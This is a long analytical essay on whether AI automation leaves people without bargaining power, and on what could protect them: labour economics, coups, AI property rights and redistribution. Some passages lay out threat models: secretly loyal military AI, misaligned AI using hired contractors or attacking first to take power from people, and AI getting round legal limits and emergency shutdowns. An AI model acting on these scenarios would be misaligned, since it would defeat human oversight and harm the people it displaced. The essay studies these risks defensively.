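Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell considers the possibility that it could not. Concertgoers pay partly to see human beings play, and a robot cannot supply that however well it plays. Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such goods could, in principle, send nearly all income to workers.

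In his example, a person's wellbeing is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of goods that people make. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to wellbeing, and human-made goods at most 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and machines can keep making more, while the number of hours people can work is limited. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices match what the last unit of each good adds to wellbeing.

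| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend their money on concerts.

Trammell doubts that the scarcity of human services will keep human work valuable after automation. Many other things, such as natural beaches, will stay scarce too. Success in wars and lawsuits depends on having more than the other side, so people may always want more machines for them. Attending a concert by human musicians also takes up an evening, and people might turn down even a free ticket if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough.

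Inventors also keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept bringing out new drinks.

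He concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it, though wages might still rise. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, but nobody knows how much such customers would pay if machines did everything else. Wages in the American arts, entertainment and recreation industry are currently less than 0.6% of GDP.

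Demand for services provided by humans would protect people only from those who prefer human providers, and an AI system with its own aims might not. A human elite might have this preference but want only a few of the best musicians and nurses. Trammell notes that a handful of star entertainers could earn most of the income that still went to labour.

### Who would buy what the machines make?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why each firm may automate even though firms need customers and unemployed people have little to spend. Many people think this need for customers must limit automation.

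Suppose ten firms compete to sell to the same workers. Automating the job of a worker who earns $100 a day saves her employer $20 a day. She used to spend half her wages on the ten firms' products, and a new job or benefits will make up only 30% of her lost income, so the firms together lose $35 a day in sales. Her employer bears a tenth of that loss, or $3.50, and comes out $16.50 ahead. If all ten firms do the same, each of them loses $15 a day for every worker it replaces. A single firm with the whole market to itself would have kept her, because it would have lost the full $35 in sales to save $20.

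Firms in this position can fully foresee the loss of customers and still have no reason to stop automating. The simplest version of the model assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry, which overstates that loss. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when owners spend some of their income there.

Another problem with the objection is that firms need customers only for what those customers offer in exchange. A baker who gives people money to buy his bread would be better off keeping the bread. A customer without a job has only her property to offer. If machines can produce what the owners want, the owners can trade with one another, and a factory that once made prams can make parts for data centres instead.

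Governments have a stronger reason than any single firm to keep people in work, because they rely on taxing employment. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's. That reason would weaken if governments came to rely instead on taxes from the owners of machines, as oil states rely on oil revenue.

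### When automation can pay for itself

Workers also help pay for automation, because banks and pension funds invest their savings. Automation that cut wages too quickly could therefore run short of money. Edhan and Hellman ask when this limit disappears.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year. Owners of buildings and equipment receive 300, owners of AI receive 200, and workers receive 500. Owners save 30% of their income and workers save 10%, so owners save 150 and workers save 50. If maintaining and extending automation costs 180 a year, owners still need 30 of the workers' savings to cover it. If AI then takes over more tasks, raising its owners' income to 350 and cutting wages to 350, owners save 195 and can pay the whole 180 themselves.

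Edhan and Hellman call this point *automation breakaway*. In the example, it comes while workers still earn more than a third of all income, and they may still do work that nobody can automate. It can come even if further automation lowers output, provided enough income shifts to the owners. Conversely, machines could do nearly all the work while investors still rely on savings from wages.

The paper offers a theory and does not estimate a date. It also classifies savings by the source of the income, so a retired teacher's dividends count as owners' income. An economy could therefore reach breakaway while millions of ordinary people owned its machines. Even so, savers have seldom had much bargaining power. Dockers can stop a port in a morning by striking, but it is hard to imagine millions of people agreeing to empty their pension funds.

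### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize a city's property has to find people willing to do it. Each of them can refuse, warn the victims or arrive late. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. The special forces they had chosen would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals are an unreliable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government put him on trial and sent other commanders.

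Coups also depend on what soldiers expect one another to do. A plotter may control only a few regiments at first, and he succeeds if the rest of the army believes he will win. Officers who doubt it have good reason to stay in barracks. A plotter with enough machines would have less need to persuade them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. The people who build military AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and tests might not reveal this loyalty before the army deployed the system. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack computers and design weapons.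 Davidson discusses the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon currently needs many people to cooperate, which limits how abhorrent the project can be. In Hadshar's view, money does not remove this limit, because a billionaire cannot easily hire people for work they find repugnant, or get very large numbers of people to work together efficiently. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the system.

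Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines elections continuing while a few people who control AI decide which candidates stand and what the public hears about them. She also thinks AI could help large numbers of people organise in their own defence.

The need for soldiers could end long before the need for workers. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and a workforce of about 170 million, so a ruler could automate his army while nearly everyone else still had a job. Workers who could still cripple the economy by striking would have some leverage over him, but he could use the automated army to break their strikes. Their protection would then depend mainly on how much of their work would suffer if they were forced to do it.

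Replacing an army with machines is still difficult. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, yet both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Machines need fuel, spare parts and software updates, so a ruler who dismissed his infantry would depend on technicians. He would have far fewer people to win over, but a single technician who changed sides might disable a whole fleet.

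The scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* assume that the AI obeys somebody. A plotter who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and would have fewer people left to monitor it. His coup could therefore make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### The people who keep AI running

Any AI system, whatever its goals, stops working if its power supply fails. Factories that make the most advanced chips use machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each machine has around 100,000 parts. People mine the materials, drive the lorries, install the servers and fix the cooling systems. A misaligned AI system that got rid of these people before it could manage without them would destroy itself.

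The need for technicians may well last longest, because so much of their work is physical. If Bara is right that some physical tasks will stay very expensive to automate, the need could last indefinitely. Much of the work also depends on the technicians' willingness to do it, so an AI system or a human elite would have a selfish reason to pay them properly.

However, an automated system that still needs technicians would not need everybody. The technicians need food, houses and doctors, so the system would also need the people who provide these, but a few tens of millions of people might be enough. It could treat them well and still take land and energy from everyone else.

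The technicians might not know whom they were helping. An AI system with access to money could hire contractors through an ordinary company, and most would have no reason to refuse.

### How much AI does now

The United States Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% had done so in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The Bureau broadened its question that November, so earlier figures are not comparable. Large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) uses the same survey to calculate a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

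A firm's use of AI is a very weak sign that it is replacing workers, since a firm may count as a user because one employee asked a chatbot to improve a letter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

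Small businesses report similar results. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had taken part in the bank's training programme, so they may not be typical. Among those using AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

Losses may show up first among people whom firms never hire. In the PYMNTS survey, businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off. American farmers similarly stopped raising foals long before they stopped using grown horses. *No Widespread Displacement* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2026) puts the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI at 19% below that of their peers. This gap does not prove that AI reduced their employment,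 and employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

AI has advanced fastest in AI research itself. The AI company Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Its competitor OpenAI said the same month that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

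AI agents did less well in an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave them research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that judging which results are worth having was harder for the agents than writing the code.

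All this is a long way from full automation. About three quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks, and no country could run its farms, power stations or army without people. We cannot infer from this how long the rest will take, because the figures for AI research rose very quickly within a single year.

We can't work out whom an economy needs from a list of tasks that AI can do. A system may read X-rays better than a radiologist in a test, but a hospital that bought it would still have to close if its nurses walked out. Dependence on workers can also fall without any advance in AI, for instance if a company finds cheaper workers abroad or stops wanting what its workers make.

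A strike measures dependence on workers more directly than a test does. When American dockworkers went on strike in 2024, ports in other countries had been using automated cranes for decades. Dorrell reports that the dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automating cranes, gates and lorries, but won protection against fully automated equipment. Machines could already do much of the dockworkers' work, but the employers could not install them in time to reopen the ports.

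## What could protect people who are no longer needed

The American dockworkers could bargain because the ports could not reopen without them. If machines ran the ports, a strike would cost the employers nothing, and the dockworkers would have to rely on whatever else stops people from robbing one another. The fourth premise is that these other restraints, such as law, conscience and the cost of using force, may not be strong enough alone. Matthew Barnett disagrees. He thinks AI systems with their own aims would probably keep respecting property law, and much of his reasoning also applies to people who own AI.

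### Why the strong might keep to the law

Barnett points out that people can work together without wanting the same things. Suppose someone hires an AI system that cares only about paperclips. It does the job and spends its wages on paperclips, and both sides are better off. He imagines a society in which many AI systems earn their living like this, while people live on investments and state benefits as retired people do now.

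A very capable AI system could earn enough to pursue its aims legally, and robbery would be riskier. A plot to seize people's property might fail, and any recruited ally might expose it. Even if people were too weak to resist, other AI systems might step in, because they would also own property and need a predictable legal order for their long-term plans. Barnett also expects AI systems to inherit human customs, so that robbing people would be as unpopular among them as robbing the old is today.

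He adds that AI systems will themselves be overtaken by newer ones, so they have a reason not to set a precedent for robbing whoever has fallen behind. The strength of this reason depends on how the newer systems would interpret the precedent. Suppose a system owns property worth 100 and could gain 10 by helping to rob people. If this raised the chance of newer systems taking everything it owned by 20 percentage points, it would expect to lose 20 and should refuse. If the newer systems saw people and older AI systems as different cases, the chance might rise by only one point, and the system would expect to lose only 1 in exchange for the 10. A system whose successor shared its aims might not fear being replaced, since the successor would use the property for the same purposes.

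Human owners of AI have similar reasons to respect the law. They rely on courts to settle who owns a data centre, and they cannot be sure that their grandchildren will be rich.

Barnett claims that AI systems need not share people's exact goals, but he accepts that they may need to absorb some human culture and be inclined to compromise. He does not claim that every possible system would behave well.

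### Retired people and small nations

Barnett uses retired people and small nations to show that the strong do not always rob the weak. Retired people no longer work, and few could defend their homes against younger people, yet in most countries their property is about as safe as anyone else's. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries per person and has roughly a thousand soldiers, but France and Germany do not invade it.

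The examples show that people can be safe without being strong or doing useful work, but both groups have protectors. Retired people have votes and working relatives, and a worker of 40 has a reason to defend pensions because he will depend on one at 70.

Automation would weaken some of these protections more than others. A pensioner's daughter could still protest on his behalf, but she could no longer go on strike. The expectation of one day joining the people who are no longer needed would not restrain an AI system, which will never become an old person. It might slightly restrain a human elite, whose members could lose their fortunes. Votes could still protect people, provided that those who control the machines still obey elected governments.

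Small nations rely on allies, as Luxembourg does on its fellow members of NATO and the European Union. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months, partly because the coalition's members cared who controlled Kuwait's oil. Nobody rescued Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and they did not regain independence until 1991.

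Conquest has become rarer since 1945, which supports Barnett's view that norms can restrain the strong. But alliances and nuclear weapons spread during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the norm against conquest, which did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. People with no useful work to offer would need powerful allies as well as norms. These allies might be AI systems or companies that feared a successful robber would target them next.

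### A law that leaves people out

A government can take one group's property without making everyone else's insecure. In 1942 Canada removed about 22,000 people of Japanese descent from its Pacific coast, most of them Canadian citizens. The next year it began selling their houses and farms without their consent and used the proceeds to pay for their internment. Other Canadians went on buying houses and signing contracts as before. The norm against taking property had some effect in 1988, when the government apologised and paid each survivor 21,000 Canadian dollars, but many of the owners had died by then.

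AI systems could likewise enforce contracts among themselves while ignoring human claims. They could easily tell human owners from AI owners, and they might not need human courts to settle their own disputes. American settlers also had great respect for one another's property but very little for that of Native nations. Barnett's argument therefore requires AI systems both to rely on property law and to believe that robbing people would endanger property owned by AI systems.

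They would have more reason to believe this if human and AI property were closely linked. Suppose an AI system had lent money to thousands of people and held their houses as security. A rule that cancelled human ownership would also put its loans at risk. But this protection could fade. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which independent AI systems respect human property and accumulate capital of their own. The AI part of the economy grows so much faster that the human share of capital gradually shrinks towards zero. Little of the AI systems' wealth would then depend on human property, though they might still compete with people for land, minerals and energy.

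### Shared law or shared values

The economist Robin Hanson defended a view like Barnett's in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would probably care more about its prices and crime rate than about whether the locals shared their opinions. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could use their savings to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

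A retired foreigner is usually welcome because she brings money she earned elsewhere. If AI systems made everything, people's savings would be claims on what those systems produced, and the systems would have to give up some of their output to honour them. Hanson's robots would therefore need a continuing reason to keep people under the common law, such as the fear of precedent that Barnett describes.

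One of Barnett's critics argues that a much more powerful party with different needs will follow shared rules only while those rules suit it, so only its values can restrain it in the long run. On this view, people are reliably safe only with AI systems that care about them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an indifferent system would have no reason to let even a little sunlight reach Earth.

The two views differ most over what happens when a system no longer benefits from obeying the law. A system that cared about people would still protect them. It might also spare tenants whose homes it could lawfully buy, which an indifferent but law-abiding system would have no reason to do.

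But developers do not know how to make sure that a system cares about people, whereas courts and property already exist. People can also rely on both kinds of protection. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested that it is probably much easier to make a system that refuses to kill anyone than one that shares every human value. Such a refusal would make trade safer even if the two sides wanted very different things. Developers could also train systems to value obeying the law for its own sake, though this would protect people only as far as the law did.

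### Why both sides might attack first

Barnett assumes that people and AI systems already live under a shared legal order. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how such an order might come about. They consider misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability, which people could not easily control but would still risk something in a conflict. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it to have other goals, while an attack by an AI system means permanently taking power away from people.

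| AI system | People | AI system's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | Ignore it | 5,000 | 0 |
| Ignores people | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ignores people | Ignore it | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The exact figures are invented, and the result depends on attackers having an advantage over defenders.

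Threatening to punish an AI system for attacking would not deter it in this situation, because it already expects people to shut it down or change its goals if they can. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would give it something to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed is too little

People might start by promising not to delete an AI system or alter its goals, though they could still make it work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient system would then get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. This looks like an improvement for both, since the system would get only 1,000 from a fight and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

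However, the system has little reason to believe the promise, because people could get 5,000 by breaking it and attacking the system after it had disarmed. As in Fearon's account of states, they would be even more tempted if they expected the system to grow stronger.

The arrangement also works only for some payoffs. Suppose attacking an unprepared opponent brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the peace, people would have to leave the system with more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. That adds up to more than 4,000, but they have only 3,999 to divide, so no right of this kind could work, although each side would still do best by attacking.

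Salib and Goldstein think the underlying weakness is that such rights are zero-sum, meaning that people lose whatever the AI system gains. The same reasoning is discouraging for people who are no longer needed. If AI systems or a human elite promised only not to harm them, the stronger party would give something up by keeping the promise and get nothing in return.

### How contracts change the calculation

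Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. Without a contract, each side would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing back. A court can remove that temptation by making whoever breaks the agreement pay.

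A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the winner would leave no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, and the gains from those add up. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack. The other two rights support the right to make contracts. An AI system that could not own property could not keep its payment, and if people were free to destroy it, their offers would be more like threats. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portuguese inquisitors, who targeted the richest Jewish merchants because they could extort money by threatening an inquisition.

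The rights do not make peace certain, because attacking is still the best reply if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the much larger rewards of trade should lead both sides to expect peace. They cite research showing less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade encourages peace between groups of people, but neither group in these cases could do without humans altogether.

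Their simple model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if deals are too infrequent, no number of them would be enough. If each side discounts the future at 10% a year and they make 1,000 deals a year, all future trade is worth about 30,000 to each side, far more than an attack worth 5,000. At 100 deals a year, it is worth about 3,000, so the attack is more attractive however long the trade would last. Peace then depends on how much the two sides trade each year, which depends on how useful people remain.

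### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing to offer. They think people could stay useful for a long time, for the reason Noah Smith gives, but concede that his reasoning fails if AI systems are short of energy rather than computing power.

If both sides can foresee that people will stop being useful, either side might attack before that happens. Suppose both know that people will have nothing to sell after the 10,000th deal. Each expects the other to attack then, so each would rather attack first, at the 9,999th. But if both expect that, each would rather attack at the 9,998th, and the same reasoning leads back to the first deal. Real dates would be much less certain, which makes early attacks less likely, but a model that relies on future trade is fragile if both sides can foresee the end of trade.

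People could still own things that AI systems wanted, such as land. An AI system could rent the land indefinitely, but if it seized the land, it could use it without paying rent. Forcing a nurse to work makes the nursing worse, while seizing a field does not make the field less useful. Trade in property therefore gives the stronger party much less reason for restraint than trade in willing work.

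Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to delay this. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or political influence, or getting better at the jobs where people still had an advantage. People could also build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. The legal limits would keep AI systems dependent on people for longer, and the emergency system would make an attack more damaging to the AI systems themselves. AI systems would have a strong interest in getting round both.

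Giving AI systems property could also speed up the loss, since they might use their earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that systems of roughly human ability would attack anyway if they had no rights. This holds if their table is accurate, but if people and AI systems would otherwise have left each other alone, granting the rights could increase the danger.

A court that wants to punish an AI system also has to know which one to punish. A program might make many copies of itself, hire other programs and delete most of the copies before anybody complains. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose that AI systems should act through "A-corps", companies that AI systems run but identifiable people own. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers needed for their goals. A fine would leave the managers with less to spend,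 so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not value it. This would deter them only while somebody could collect the fine. A-corps could also meet the ownership requirement with only a few human owners.

### Giving everyone a share of the machines

People could use the bargaining power they still have to secure other sources of income and influence. These measures mainly protect against a human elite. Growiec and colleagues, who survey many of them, note that redistribution would become irrelevant if AI systems chose to ignore human property and take all the capital.

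They expect most income to go eventually to the owners of the physical equipment that AI needs, such as chips and robots. AI software could be copied onto any suitable machine, so the supply of machines would limit production. Ownership of such wealth is very unequal today. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everybody has the same and 1 means one person has everything, they put American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares above 0.9.

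Under *universal basic capital*, everybody would receive a right to part of the income from capital. In one version, large companies would have to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would divide the income equally. The payments would rise automatically as the companies grew. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, or ownership would become concentrated again. Something like this happened in Russia. In 1992, the government began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry, partly through later deals with the government.

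A legislature could cancel the rights or cut the payments. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that the law allowed this. The next governor won office after promising larger payments, so voters had some power to resist, but the legislature has often paid less than he wanted. A constitutional guarantee would be harder to break than an ordinary law, at least while governments obeyed the courts.

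The companies' managers could also reduce the shares' value, for example by moving valuable work to a new company that the fund did not own. Voting shares would let the public replace those managers, but a right to dividends alone would not. A country would have even less power over the managers if its AI belonged to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

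### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies commonly charge by the *token*, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend more research on taxing these charges. If a customer in Greece paid $20 for an AI service and the tax were 10%, the Greek government would receive $2, even if the computers were in Virginia. A tax on profits would be easier to avoid, because a company can record its profits in another country. Taxing the charges would also raise money for countries with no leading AI companies.

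An AI company might under-report its tokens or hide the ones a model used to work out an answer. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to count them independently. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount based on typical use, and as a last resort inspectors could examine the model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two methods. A business could also avoid the count by running a freely available model on its own machines, so governments might need a register of advanced chips.

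The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that bought AI services to replace its accountants would apparently not pay it, although Irwin and colleagues also worry about firms evading the tax by running their own models. If owners of AI came to trade mostly with one another, a tax on the public's purchases would miss most of the economy.

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually become irrelevant, because software would earn a falling share of income. If AI services made up 20% of an economy, a 10% tax on them would raise 2% of national income. If their share fell to 1%, the same tax would raise only 0.1%. A tax on chips, robots and other capital would stay effective longer in their model, though owners could try to move the capital abroad.

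Foreign governments might also force a country to drop the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, which American companies dominated, the United States threatened to retaliate with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate than one country.

Proponents of a token tax urge governments to introduce it early, before governments come to live on income from AI and lose their reasons to look after citizens. A government in that position would still want the revenue from the tax, but it might stop spending on citizens. The tax could even make it more like a rentier state.

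### Paying everyone an income

A universal basic income would give everybody a regular payment whether or not they worked. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has introduced one permanently, and that its effect on inequality depends mainly on who pays for it. If a tax on capital funded it, incomes could end up similar to those under universal basic capital, but a few owners would still hold the capital and would have more reason to avoid the tax or campaign against it.

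A government could let the payment fall relative to average income without cutting it. Suppose it paid everyone $10,000 a year when average income was $50,000, and the economy then grew by 10% a year per person. After 20 years the payment would have fallen from 20% of average income to about 3%. It might still buy plenty of machine-made goods, but it would buy much less land or housing if their prices had risen with other people's incomes. Linking the payment to income from capital would prevent this. Growiec and colleagues predict that owners would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

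Owners who need customers have a selfish reason to support some redistribution. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines how much redistribution they would support for this reason when the owners of technology hold political power. In his model, people buy goods in order of need, starting with necessities. Suppose each person earns 10 from unskilled work, and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without redistribution, people buy the first ten goods, and the maker of the twelfth sells nothing. A tax of one third on profits would pay each person an extra 2, just enough to buy the eleventh and twelfth goods.

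The maker of the twelfth good wants this tax because he would keep two thirds of a profit that he wouldn't make without it. A baker, whose bread people buy first, would sell as much without the tax, so he doesn't want it. If the makers of luxuries controlled policy, people would get an income, but only as large as those makers needed. Saint-Paul finds that if owners competed for influence by lobbying, the makers of necessities could prevent any redistribution.

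People in this example still earn a wage. In Saint-Paul's equations, the payments shrink in proportion to that wage and reach zero when it does. The need for customers therefore protects people least when they depend on it most, and an AI system that sold nothing to people would not need them as customers.

### Keeping the vote

Voters can defend the other measures by removing a government that cuts their dividends or basic income. But they need officials to count the votes and a losing government to leave office. In 1896 Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters. Two years later the state adopted a constitution with new tests for voters, and by 1904 fewer than 1,400 Black voters were registered. The US Constitution had banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but federal courts and governments did little to enforce the ban. Black workers lost the vote even though Louisiana's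 planters still needed their labour.

In that case human officials carried out the exclusion. Officials can also prevent an exclusion by refusing to falsify a result, unless a president can replace them with obedient AI systems. A country could guard against this by reserving certain posts for people, even when machines would be cheaper. It might require human judges and election officials, for instance, and the consent of several human officers before the army used force at home. The state would then still depend on people to some extent, by law, after the economy no longer did.

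A government could repeal such a law too, but while the law was in force, a government that wanted to ignore it would need the cooperation of the people in those posts, and some might refuse. The protection would be weaker if rival countries gained a military advantage by automating the same posts, because each government could then claim that it had to do the same. Governments could agree to keep people in those posts. Inspectors could check a courtroom or a polling station easily enough, but it would be much harder to confirm that a human officer still had the power to stop an automated army.
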